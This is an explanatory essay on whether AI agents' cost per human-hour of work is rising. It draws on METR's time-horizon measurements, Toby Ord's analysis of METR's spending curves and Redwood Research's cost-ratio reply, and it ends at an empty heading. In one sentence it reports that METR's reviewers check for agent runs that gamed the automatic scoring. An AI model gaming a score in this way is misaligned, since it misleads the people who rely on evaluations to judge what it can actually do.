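# Toby Ord on whether the hourly cost of AI agents is rising

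## What METR's time horizons measure and what they leave out about cost

AI agents are language models that use software tools to work through a task step by step. The tasks they can finish have been getting longer for years. In December 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether each hour's worth of that work is also getting more expensive. If it is, forecasts that only extend the trend in task length will predict cheap machine labour sooner than it arrives.

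Ord's "hourly" cost is the cost of running a model on a task at the limit of its ability, divided by the hours a human would need for the same task. If agents manage tasks three times as long each year, they stay as competitive with people as before when the cost per task also triples, and become less competitive when it grows faster. Ord took both the costs and the human times from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. METR designed its figures to track ability, so they need some care when used to measure cost.

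### How METR makes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's central measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. In a 56-minute task, the programmer writes a program to convert data from one format to another and has to work out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors.

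METR hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on its tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses other evidence, such as expert estimates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the running record of its results, each agent then gets six independent runs at every task, up to a limit on time and on tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, and the unit in which providers price its use. The runs are scored automatically, though reviewers also look for runs that gamed the scoring.

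METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's record, which converts the length of a task into a probability of success. With p for that probability and t for the human time, the curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b ln t

where a and b are the two numbers that best match the agent's results. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = e^(a/b). The other number of interest is b, which sets how quickly success falls away as tasks lengthen. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were roughly five times shorter than those at 50%, which works out at a b of about 0.86. An agent with that curve would solve some 64% of tasks half as long as its horizon and 36% of tasks twice as long.

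Those percentages are averages over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every run and failed another third on every run. Its results on the rest varied from run to run.

The hours in a time horizon are the hours a person would need for the task, though people often mistake them for the time the agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and METR does not report their running times because these depend so much on the provider and the setup. Ord's hourly cost is therefore the agent's cost divided by the time a person would need, not by the time the agent runs. If an agent uses $20 of computing on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however long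 the agent runs.

The hourly cost also depends on whose hours are counted. METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR likens the professionals it timed to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who knows little about the project. Kwa and colleagues ran a small test on METR's own code and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the people who maintained the code. If a maintainer could do the earlier $20 task five times faster than the contractor, in 24 minutes, the agent would cost $50 per maintainer-hour. If the maintainer were 18 times faster, it would cost $180. Comparing an agent's hourly cost with a software engineer's wage therefore compares the agent with an engineer who is new to the job.

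### The trend and where it stands

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January 2026 with 228 tasks and found the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days. The doubling time was 131 days counting only from 2023, and 89 days counting from 2024. The earlier set of tasks had given 165 and 109 days for those two periods, so part of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. Horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, although the model itself had not changed. If spending stayed the same, that revision alone would cut GPT-5's hourly cost by about a third.

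By then METR was running short of tasks that the best models could not do. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR, gives the estimated time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

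METR has since changed how it measures time horizons. It published its newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Agents did much worse on work that called for judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Ord's evidence comes from a chart that METR made for GPT-5,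 so it covers only agents with horizons of a couple of hours at most, far shorter than those of today's leading models.

METR's time horizons for individual models are less certain than the long-run trend. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, said that the error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and that the slope of the trend mattered more than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. It carries the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final results, and the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variant. Accounting for failed human attempts raises individual horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

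An error that stretches every horizon by the same factor changes the hourly cost in dollars, but not its growth rate over time. It therefore affects any claim that an agent is cheaper or more expensive than a person.

### Token budgets and plateaus

METR wants to measure the best a model can do regardless of cost, so it gives the model a generous token budget (the most tokens it may use on one attempt) and checks afterwards that a larger budget would not have helped much. Performance rises with the budget at first and then levels off, and the headline time horizon is the level it reaches.

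A couple of months before publishing, Ord asked METR for the cost of its benchmark runs, originally hoping to simply plot each model's cost against its release date. METR pointed out that this would not work because its total spending on a model is sometimes just enough to reach the plateau and sometimes many times more. Overspending does no harm when the goal is only to measure the plateau's height.

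For example, two models might both reach a two-hour horizon, and both would reach it with $10 per attempt. If the evaluator stops one at $12 but lets the other run to $100, the second will seem far more expensive to anyone comparing the bills, even though the models differ only in where the evaluator stopped them.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 is a real example. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget it had used up to then, and observed only modest gains beyond 5 million. It set the limit this high partly because OpenAI's interface for the model lacked a setting that METR's scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent) normally relied on, which made the scaffold use more tokens for every action. A run that finishes early doesn't use the whole budget, but the example shows that the cost of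 an evaluation can depend only loosely on what the result required.

What Ord needed was the point where the plateau begins, and for that one has to see how the horizon grows as spending rises.

### How the spending charts work

METR had published charts of this kind, which it used to check that it had not stopped its agents too soon. Ord used the dollar version, from METR's August 2025 page on GPT-5. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a version in tokens and explains how the chart was made.

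Every attempt by a given model has the same token budget, whether the task takes a person one minute or eight hours. To calculate the model's 50% horizon at a smaller budget, say one million tokens, METR keeps the results of runs that finished within that budget and counts all others as failures, including those that later succeeded. This horizon is the point above one million on the chart. At two million tokens, more runs have finished, some of them successfully, so the horizon is longer. METR repeats the calculation up to the full budget to trace the whole curve.

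In the dollar version, the horizontal axis shows the inference cost of those tokens, which is the cost of running a trained model, not of training it. Both axes are logarithmic. Ord notes that the chart's line for human professionals is close to straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The agents' curves flatten as the cost increases.

Each position on the horizontal axis is a spending limit that applies to every task, not the average amount spent or the amount spent on successful runs. An agent might solve a two-hour task for $3 and still appear on the chart at $20, because it needed a $20 limit to finish enough other runs to raise its overall horizon to two hours. One of the main replies to Ord starts from this difference between the limit and actual spending. The method may also understate what agents can do with small budgets. The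 agent measured at one million tokens had a much larger allowance and no reason to hurry, so it might have submitted sooner under a real one-million-token limit.

Part of a curve's shape may also come from using human time to measure difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, one would expect an agent's curve to rise quickly through the minutes and slow down in the hours, even if extra tokens improved its underlying ability at a steady rate.

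Some of the curves have an odd, sudden jump at the right-hand end, after a long flat stretch. METR attributes this to a message that tells agents to submit their solution when they are close to running out of tokens. An agent that has had a good answer for some time but keeps checking it counts as a failure at every budget up to the point where the message prompts it to submit. Many runs submit at nearly the same point, so the horizon rises sharply there.

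Ord infers from the jump that the models must still have been making progress during the flat stretch before it, even though the chart doesn't show it. The chart records the success at the cost of the whole budget, but the agent may have done the useful work for much less. If METR had set a lower budget, the reminder would have come earlier, and so would the jump.

METR warned that comparing models' absolute token use on the token version of the chart can mislead, because the models run through different interfaces and scaffolds. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, uses extra tokens for every action. The choice of scaffold can also change the horizon. In a preliminary test on a somewhat different set of tasks, METR ran the same model in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and estimated a horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in the usual one.

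The warning matters more for comparing models than for studying a single model's curve. If a clumsy interface makes a model use twice as many tokens for everything, its whole curve shifts to the right on a logarithmic axis but keeps its shape, so one can still see where that model's returns begin to diminish. The distance between its curve and another model's is much less trustworthy, and a claim that costs are rising from one model to the next depends on those distances.

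## Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

Ord had reason to suspect that hourly costs were rising before he looked at any chart. By his figures, models have grown about 4,000 times larger over the seven years of METR's trend, and agents now generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If the computation per token is proportional to the model's size, today's agents do 400 million times as much computation per task as GPT-2 did. The true figure is probably lower, because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Over the same years, the time horizon grew roughly 3,600-fold, from a few seconds to a few hours. For the hourly cost to have stayed level, a unit of computation would have to be about 110,000 times cheaper. Better hardware and more efficient methods have cut the cost enormously, but not obviously by that much.

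In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast, Ord explained why the shift to models that reason at length could push costs up further. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use, but it pays for inference every time. Ord estimated that each time a company uses extra inference to get the benefit of ten times more pre-training (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), the cost per use rises tenfold. Two generations of GPT models correspond to about 10,000 times more pre-training. Work that might have cost $1 an hour could then cost $10,000 an hour when it first becomes possible. At that price, the new capability would have little effect at first.

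Whether agents become more expensive relative to people depends on how fast costs grow compared with horizons. If horizons triple every year, the hourly cost falls by a third when the cost of a task at the horizon doubles, stays level when it triples, and doubles when it grows sixfold. Ord found that people's guesses varied widely. Some assumed that the total cost of a task was staying flat, which would mean a steep fall in the hourly cost. He thought the hourly cost could plausibly be rising, and compared this to Formula 1 racing, because METR's trend would then show what the best agents can do when money hardly matters.

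### Reading hourly costs off the curves

Write c for the spending limit on each task and h(c) for the time horizon an agent reaches at that limit. The hourly cost is then

k = c / h(c)

Both axes of METR's chart are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. This is because log h = log c − log k, where h is the hourly cost, c is the spending and k is the number of hours. Lines further to the left represent lower hourly costs, and spending ten times as much for the same number of hours makes the hourly cost ten times as high.

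For each agent, Ord drew the leftmost of these lines that still touches its curve. The point of contact is the agent's "sweet spot", where its hourly cost is lowest. The hourly cost falls when 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1% and rises when the gain is less than 1%, so the lowest point comes where the curve's slope is exactly 1.

Suppose an agent with a spending limit of c dollars has a horizon of h(c) = 2c² / (c² + 100) hours, an S-shaped curve that levels off at two hours. With a $2 limit, it manages tasks of under five minutes, at $26 an hour. With $10, it reaches one hour at $10 an hour, the lowest rate for any limit. With $44, it reaches 1.9 hours, but the rate rises back to $23 an hour.

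The sweet spot is where the average cost of an hour is lowest. Ord mistakenly describes it as the point where diminishing marginal returns set in, which is the curve's inflection point when drawn on ordinary axes. On an S-shaped curve, the sweet spot comes after that point. The invented agent's returns start to diminish at about $5.80, but the average keeps improving as long as each extra dollar adds more to the horizon than the average dollar before it. The tenth dollar adds 6.3 minutes, while the first nine added an average of 6.0 minutes each. The eleventh adds only 5.7, which lowers the average. The mistake doesn't affect Ord's cost readings, because he found the sweet spots using the lines, not the inflection point.

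METR's headline horizons come from much further along the curve, so Ord also needed a marker for the start of the plateau. He chose the point where the slope has dropped to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so that 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%, and called it the saturation point. He could not use the end of each curve because METR let some agents run far longer on the plateau than others. Ord grants that the fraction is somewhat arbitrary, though the resulting points are roughly where one would place them by eye. Sudden jumps at the end of some curves remain a difficulty, because a curve that flattens and then rises again has no single obvious start to its plateau.

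If an agent's curve flattens steadily, the definitions imply that its hourly cost is higher at the saturation point than at the sweet spot. A steep rise along one agent's curve is therefore not evidence of whether newer agents cost more than older ones. Ord had to compare the agents with each other to find that out.

### What the agents cost

On the chart, human software engineers cost $120 an hour at best. xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the cheapest sweet spots, at about 40 cents an hour. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, has the most expensive, at $40. The agents' horizons differ by a factor of about 15, while their lowest hourly costs differ by a factor of 100.

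Near their plateaus, agents often cost 10 to 100 times as much per hour as at their sweet spots. Grok 4's hourly cost rises from 40 cents to $13. On tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 costs $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate, or $525 per task. Ord remarks that this is a lot to pay for an agent that fails half the time.

For example, GPT-5's hourly cost rises from about $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, or from roughly $10 to $240 per task. Spending about 25 times as much makes the horizon 2.7 times as long, so over that range, doubling the spending limit lengthens it by less than a quarter. The last hour and a quarter of horizon costs an extra $230, or $184 for each added hour. That is more than human labour costs, even though GPT-5's average hourly cost has only just reached the human rate.

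Ord then plotted task length against cost at every agent's sweet spot, and did the same for the saturation points, which are closer to what METR reports. In both plots he saw a weak but clear tendency for longer tasks to cost more, per hour as well as in total. He concluded that the best performance may soon be impractically expensive.

His argument holds even if agents still cost less than people. If each new record costs more per hour than the last, a forecast based on the records gives the date when agents can first do a task, which is earlier than the date when prices have fallen enough to make it worth paying them to do it.

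Some of Ord's own figures don't fit well with a rise over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and Grok 4 from July 2025, yet they have the same hourly cost at their sweet spots. GPT-5 came out four months after o3 and reaches a longer horizon at about a third of o3's hourly cost. Much of the spread in the chart is between companies, with OpenAI's reasoning models at the expensive end.

### The prices of OpenAI's models

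Ord was puzzled that those models cost so much more than the ones from Anthropic and xAI. METR's page indicated that their prices were still estimates, based on the price of o1, an earlier and particularly expensive OpenAI model. Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower, which would shift the curves to the left, and he warned against relying on the finding that some agents cost as much as people.

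If the real prices were a fifth of the estimates, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its full horizon and GPT-5 $24 an hour on two-hour tasks, both well below the human rate. The spread between the cheapest and most expensive sweet spots would shrink from a factor of 100 to 20.

Correcting METR's overestimated prices would also weaken the trend, because the error affects only some agents. These include o3, which has the highest costs, and GPT-5, which has the longest horizon, so the correction would lower the end of the plot where horizons are long and costs are high. If METR had overestimated every agent's price by the same factor, the comparison between agents would still hold.

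An appendix to Ord's essay tries to avoid the problem by using the token chart from METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That chart covers more models and doesn't include prices. Longer horizons still go with greater token use. The gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest is smaller than on the dollar chart, which supports Ord's suspicion that the dollar figures were too high. But a token from a large model costs more to produce than one from a small model, and METR warned against comparing models' token use in this way. The appendix makes it less likely that the o1 prices created the whole pattern, but it cannot show how fast dollar costs are rising.

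Ord was also surprised to see in the token chart that o1 does better than o3 and GPT-5 when the token budget is small. The newer models do better only with larger budgets. He had expected a model with more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, to do better than its predecessor at every budget.

### Two meanings of "exponentially"

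Ord's title asks whether costs are rising exponentially, and the word could refer to time or to task length. Suppose that, from one model to the next, the cost of a task at the horizon grows as a power a of the horizon. The hourly cost then grows as the horizon to the power a − 1. If horizons double every d months, the hourly cost doubles every

d / (a − 1) months

whenever a is greater than 1. When a equals 1 the hourly cost stays level, and below 1 it falls.

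With METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and an a of 1.5, the hourly cost would double every 262 days. It would double every 655 days with an a of 1.2, and every 131 days with an a of 2. Ord did not fit a line to his points, so his essay gives no value for a, and the points are scattered so loosely that very different values would fit them.

Growth of this kind is exponential in time but much slower than exponential in task length. With an a of 1.5, going from a two-hour task to a ten-hour task multiplies the cost by about 11. If cost instead doubled with every extra hour of task length, the same step would multiply it by 256. Agents would then become too expensive to use within a few more doublings of the horizon, but nothing in Ord's plots points to that.

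Ord infers the change in hourly cost over time from METR's trend rather than plotting hourly cost against release date, which he lists among the things a better analysis would do. He reasons that longer horizons go with higher hourly costs and horizons are growing exponentially, so hourly costs should be growing exponentially too. This inference works if the relation between agents on the chart also holds from one generation to the next. The comparisons of Grok 4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of GPT-5 with o3 give reason to doubt that it does.

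### How much Ord concludes

Ord claims "moderate evidence" that the cost of reaching METR's horizons is growing exponentially, that the hourly cost is too, and that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as people. The evidence for these three claims is far from equal. Total costs would rise with the horizon even if agents stayed as cost-competitive with people as before, because longer tasks take more work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found support for this when it plotted the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve a task against the time a person needs. The minimum was higher for longer tasks, though with a lot of variation, and AISI had tested only cybersecurity and software engineering. The claim about hourly cost is true only if the total cost rises faster than the horizon, and the evidence for that is Ord's two scatter plots. The claim about human rates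 depends heavily on the o1 prices.

Ord infers from these findings that growing and unsustainable spending on inference accounts for part of METR's trend, and that practical use will fall further and further behind it. The delay can grow even when costs rise and prices fall at steady rates. For illustration, if the hourly cost of the newest agents doubles every year while the price of any given ability halves every six months, an agent that arrives at twice the affordable price becomes affordable after six months. The next year's agent arrives at four times the affordable price and takes a year. Affordable horizons would still grow exponentially, but each doubling would take 50% longer than in METR's trend.

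Besides a plot against release date, Ord wanted a larger, more representative set of models, a way to handle the final jumps, a check on OpenAI's prices, and properly fitted trend lines. He expected that METR could do this fairly easily and hoped it would.

### Ord's later exchanges

The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 February 2026, along with the rest of Ord's series on the limits of scaling up AI. He told a reader there that he had used only a subset of METR's data, which was enough to raise the question and show what an answer might look like, but not to settle it. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he described his result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend", having called it "moderate evidence" in December.

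A week later, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separated spending more because the tasks are bigger from spending a larger share of what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second makes AI labour less competitive. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from agents taking on bigger tasks at a similar share of the human cost, and illustrated the idea with invented curves. Ord's hourly cost already makes much the same separation, because dividing by the horizon removes the growth in task size. Ord and Greenblatt disagree about what the data show after that adjustment.

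Ord answered that the early part of METR's curves is even steeper than Greenblatt assumed. He estimated by eye that some have a slope of 5 or more. At a slope of 5, doubling the spending would lengthen the horizon 32-fold and cut the hourly cost to a sixteenth. Greenblatt replied that these curves come from cutting agents off early, so they don't show the best an agent could do at each budget. Ord accepted the point. It means the true sweet spots could be cheaper than the ones he found, and part of the steep early rise may come from METR's method.

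Ord also observed that sweet spots and saturation points can become more expensive, in total and per hour, even when a new model beats the old one at every budget. He is right about saturation points. For example, an old agent might level off at one hour for $10, while a new one also reaches one hour for $10 but can go on to four hours for $100. The hourly cost at the plateau has risen from $10 to $25, though a one-hour task costs no more than before. But the hourly cost at the sweet spot cannot rise, because a model that reaches a longer horizon at every budget is already cheaper per hour at the budget where the old one was cheapest. Ord's sweet-spot plot is therefore the better test of whether agents are becoming worse value overall. The saturation points are relevant to his claim about forecasts, because the forecasts rely on each model's longest horizon.

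Ben West, another participant in Tremlett and Ord's thread, questioned whether hours are the right unit of value. Dividing by human hours assumes that a task twice as long is worth twice as much, which West found implausible. If the ability to finish long projects is worth more than the hours they contain, buyers may accept a rising hourly cost. West pointed to an argument by OpenAI that its computing power and revenue had both been tripling each year. Ord doubted OpenAI's explanation that the computing power was causing the revenue, and thought it more likely that growing revenue was paying for more computing. His objection leaves open how the value of an agent's work changes with the length of the task.

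The economist Basil Halperin asked about the cost of work that must be far more reliable than 50%. In an earlier essay, Ord had modelled an agent as having a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. On that model, an agent that succeeds half the time on a 70-minute task succeeds 99% of the time on a one-minute task. Ord calculated that if the long task costs $100, the short one costs a seventieth of that, or $1.43, so the hourly cost is the same. He therefore expected the hourly cost to follow roughly the same trend at either level of reliability, but called any such estimate especially dicey. A later analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on, and its estimates of 99% horizons differed from METR's by a factor of 20.

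On 16 February Ord predicted a bit of slowdown in 2026, but said his case was more about an appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. Companies could still increase reinforcement learning perhaps tenfold before it used as much computing as pre-training, and then tenfold again. He also said he would not be surprised if METR's horizons kept growing, partly because of higher spending on inference, since a benchmark that ignores cost may barely show the problem. On Ord's account, horizons can keep doubling while hourly costs rise, so only data on what the agents cost to run can test his case.

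## The reply that successful runs stay cheap

Greenblatt had to use invented curves to illustrate his disagreement with Ord. On 27 March 2026 Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from powerful AI, published an analysis that tests the same idea on METR's records of individual runs. It concludes that the best recent models solve tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. If that is right, inference bills are growing because agents take on longer tasks, and work becomes affordable to automate at about the time METR's trend predicts. Ord commented on a draft, but his analysis and Redwood's still reach opposite conclusions.

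### From tokens to a cost ratio

The analysis rests on the cost ratio, which is the inference cost of a run that solves a task divided by what a human would cost for the same task:

cost ratio = (tokens used × average price per token) / human cost

METR's public data include the human cost of each task and, for most runs, the number of tokens the agent used. They don't separate the tokens a model reads from the tokens it writes, which have different prices. Redwood Research therefore used the simple average of the two prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs $6 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, an average of $18. At that price, a run of 200,000 tokens would cost $3.60, which is 3% of the $120 a person might charge for an hour's work.

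The approximation is rough. A run that was almost all reading would really cost a third of the estimate, and one that was almost all writing would cost two-thirds more than the estimate. Anthropic's own prices for the model are half of OpenRouter's. A few models had no listed price, so the analysis used substitutes, such as o1's price for o1-preview. METR had recorded the exact cost of a handful of tasks, and for those the equal split between reading and writing was reasonably accurate. Errors of this size can't turn 3% into 100%, and they could distort a trend only if they grew or shrank steadily from older models to newer ones.

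### Newer models, longer tasks and tighter limits

To compare models at the edge of their ability, Redwood Research selected each model's successful runs on tasks between about 0.8 and 1.3 times as long as its 50% horizon. For a two-hour horizon, these tasks take roughly an hour and a half to two and a half hours. As horizons grew from minutes to hours, the median cost ratio of these runs stayed well below 1 and showed no upward trend. Using a narrower or wider range of tasks made no difference. The comparison covers more and newer models than Ord's does, and it doesn't use o1's prices for o3 and GPT-5.

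The median could be flat near the horizon even if successes on much longer tasks, which also help to raise a model's horizon, were expensive. The analysis therefore compared the cost ratios of successful runs across task lengths. It left out tasks under 90 seconds, because METR ran most of those in a different scaffold. The ratios fall as tasks get longer. Agents solve few long tasks and may solve mainly the ones that happen to be cheap, so this probably doesn't mean that they are more efficient at long work. But only solved tasks raise the horizon, and the long tasks that agents solved cost no more, relative to human labour, than the short ones.

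Even a low ratio can amount to a substantial sum on a long task. At $120 an hour, an eight-hour task costs $960 in human labour, and 3% of that is about $29. This matters for comparing the result with Ord's.

Redwood Research also calculated what would happen to the trend if buyers refused to spend more than a set fraction of the human cost. It defined an "affordable" 50% horizon as the longest task for which

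P(success) × P(cost within the limit, given success) ≥ ½

Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks of a certain length and 80% of those solutions cost less than the limit. The product is 56%, so tasks of that length are within the model's affordable horizon. If only 60% of the solutions cost less than the limit, the product would be 42% and the tasks would be beyond that horizon. The analysis fits a separate curve to each probability because, as tasks get longer, models succeed less often but their successful runs are more likely to meet the limit.

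After 2024, the length of task that agents had a 50% chance of completing doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or limited to a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the cost of human labor. With human labor at $120 an hour, the strictest limit allows the agent $3.75 for each hour a human would need. For an 80% chance of success, the length doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

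These figures bear on Ord's prediction that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend. A limit that shortens every horizon by the same factor causes a fixed delay. The delay grows only if horizons under the limit double more slowly than unlimited ones. If unlimited horizons double every 3.0 months and those under the strictest limit every 3.3, the delay would grow by about five weeks for each year of progress. However, some models can't meet the strictest limits at all, so fewer data points support the trend under those limits.

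Of the three results, the one for affordable horizons is the hardest to attribute to agents succeeding only on cheap tasks. A run that goes over the limit counts as a failure, so a model that solved only a few cheap tasks would have a short affordable horizon. Buyers could apply the same rule by stopping each run at the limit. They would first need a rough estimate of how long the task would take a person, which METR knows for its benchmark but a buyer may have to guess.

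### The objection to Ord's hourly cost

Redwood Research objects that the spending limit in Ord's calculation has to cover tasks much longer than the 50% horizon. METR fits a single curve to all of an agent's results, so solving a few more four-hour tasks lengthens the horizon even if the horizon is under two hours. The limit must therefore be high enough to cover a four-hour task, but Ord's method divides it by the shorter horizon.

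For GPT-5, the analysis estimated how much tasks of each length contributed to the growth in the horizon as the limit rose, by removing the newly solved tasks of that length at each step and refitting the curve. Below $1, most of the growth came from tasks of under 16 minutes. Above $10, it came mainly from tasks of four to 16 hours, which raised the horizon from about two hours towards three and a half. GPT-5's median successful run on a task of one to two hours cost $1.29, but under Ord's method the horizon reaches that range only when the limit is more than $10.

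A simple example shows how much of the gap the difference between task length and horizon can explain. Suppose an agent solves four-hour tasks at $3 an hour, or $12 each, and needs those successes to reach a horizon of 1.6 hours. Dividing $12 by 1.6 gives $7.50 an hour, two and a half times the real rate. Redwood Research estimates the actual overstatement at 9 to 64 times. If the difference in length accounts for a factor of 2.5, something else must account for a further factor of 3.6 to 26.

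The rest must come mainly from the wide spread of costs between runs. The limit has to cover the most expensive runs that the horizon depends on, but the claimed overstatement compares it with the median run, which makes the gap look larger than it would to a buyer. If four successful runs cost $1, $1, $2 and $20, the median is $1.50, but the average is $6, and the buyer's bill depends on the average. The average costs in METR's data are also much lower than the rates from Ord's method, but the range of 9 to 64 applies only to the median.

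The overstatement also can't be used to correct Ord's published figures directly, because Redwood Research used its own price estimates and replaced Ord's saturation point with the spending needed to reach 95% of a model's full horizon. Its version of Ord's method gives $5 to $59 an hour, whereas Ord's own readings go up to $350 for o3.

If costs were overstated by the same factor for every model, Ord's trend would remain. But the factor varies about sevenfold between models, and Redwood Research considers this too noisy to support conclusions about a trend. Random errors wouldn't make costs rise systematically with the horizon, but Ord's chart has so few models that such errors could produce a weak correlation by chance.

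Redwood Research suspects that the method also inflates costs at the sweet spots, where each agent's hourly cost is lowest, though perhaps by less. It did not calculate by how much. The main reason to distrust the sweet-spot figures is still that they use o1's prices for o3 and GPT-5.

### Weak points in the 3% figure

If an agent mostly solves the cheaper tasks near its 50% horizon, the cost of its successes reflects only the easier work. Redwood Research acknowledges this and places more weight on the trend than on the level. It also repeated the calculation at each model's 80% horizon, where agents solve most of the tasks and this selection can have less effect. The ratios were again well below 1 and did not rise across models, although o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive. However, the 80% horizons are roughly five times shorter, so this check covers much easier work.

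Including failed runs raises the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily on tasks they don't solve. It changes little for most other models, and there is still no upward trend. This makes it less likely that a rise in cost has been missed because successful runs are cheap. It can't rule that out, because we can't tell from the cost of a failed run how much more spending the agent would have needed to succeed, or whether any amount would have been enough.

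Differences between scaffolds are harder to remove. METR had warned against comparing models' token use for this reason, and Redwood Research found no data in which every model used the same scaffold. It argues that scaffolds would have to change costs manyfold to affect the trend noticeably. The level of costs certainly leaves a wide margin, since a successful run at 3% of a person's cost would have to become about 33 times as expensive to match it. Costs could also be lower than METR's data suggest, because its agents were trying to solve the tasks, not to save money.

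That margin depends partly on whom the agent is compared with. METR's own maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors, so if both earned the same wage, a run at 3% of a contractor's cost would come to 15 to 54% of a maintainer's. The agent would still be cheaper when it succeeded, but the saving would leave much less to cover failures and the time someone spends checking its work.

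Models may also do unusually well on benchmark tasks because their training included similar ones. Redwood Research accepts that this could lower the measured costs, but sees no reason why it would lower them more at long horizons than at short ones. One possible reason is that newer models, which have longer horizons, may also have had more training on such tasks. In that case, costs could stay flat on the benchmark while rising on unfamiliar work.

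A reader of Greenblatt's post raised a related doubt about work outside benchmarks. Engineers spend much of their day working out what the task is, using their knowledge of the product, its users and the organisation. An agent without that knowledge may explore many wrong approaches, and their number could grow faster than the task does. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they would show little of this cost.

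### An earlier estimate from METR

Before Ord published his essay, METR researcher David Rein, who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper, described agents as cheap in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in late September 2025. METR was then limiting each attempt to about 8 million tokens, roughly as much text as six Bibles. Rein thought that on the longer tasks this was at least ten times cheaper than paying a human with the relevant expertise. He didn't have exact figures, and noted that caching, which lets providers charge less for text a model has already processed, would reduce the cost considerably.

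Rein's estimate is for an agent that uses its whole token allowance, so it is closer to Ord's spending limit than to the cost of a typical success. At Anthropic's prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with equal numbers of input and output tokens and no caching, 8 million tokens cost $72. A person paid $120 an hour costs $960 for an eight-hour task, about 13 times as much, and $240 for a two-hour task, about 3.3 times as much. A tenfold cost advantage is plausible for the longest tasks METR had at the time, but an agent that used its full allowance on shorter tasks would have a much smaller one.

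In the AXRP interview, Rein also said he expected very long tasks to become expensive as models got better at using extra computation, and that it would be important to measure the best success rate available at each level of cost. METR has since proposed its own cost measure, the expenditure horizon, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports.

Redwood Research also expects that spending more could make agents more capable, but sees this as a reason to expect automation sooner. If progress so far has not depended on a rising cost ratio, any gains from raising it would add to the existing trend. Redwood concedes that the first AIs with human-level intelligence may cost more than human labour, but expects cheap ones to follow soon.

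### What the limit, the successes and the bill each measure

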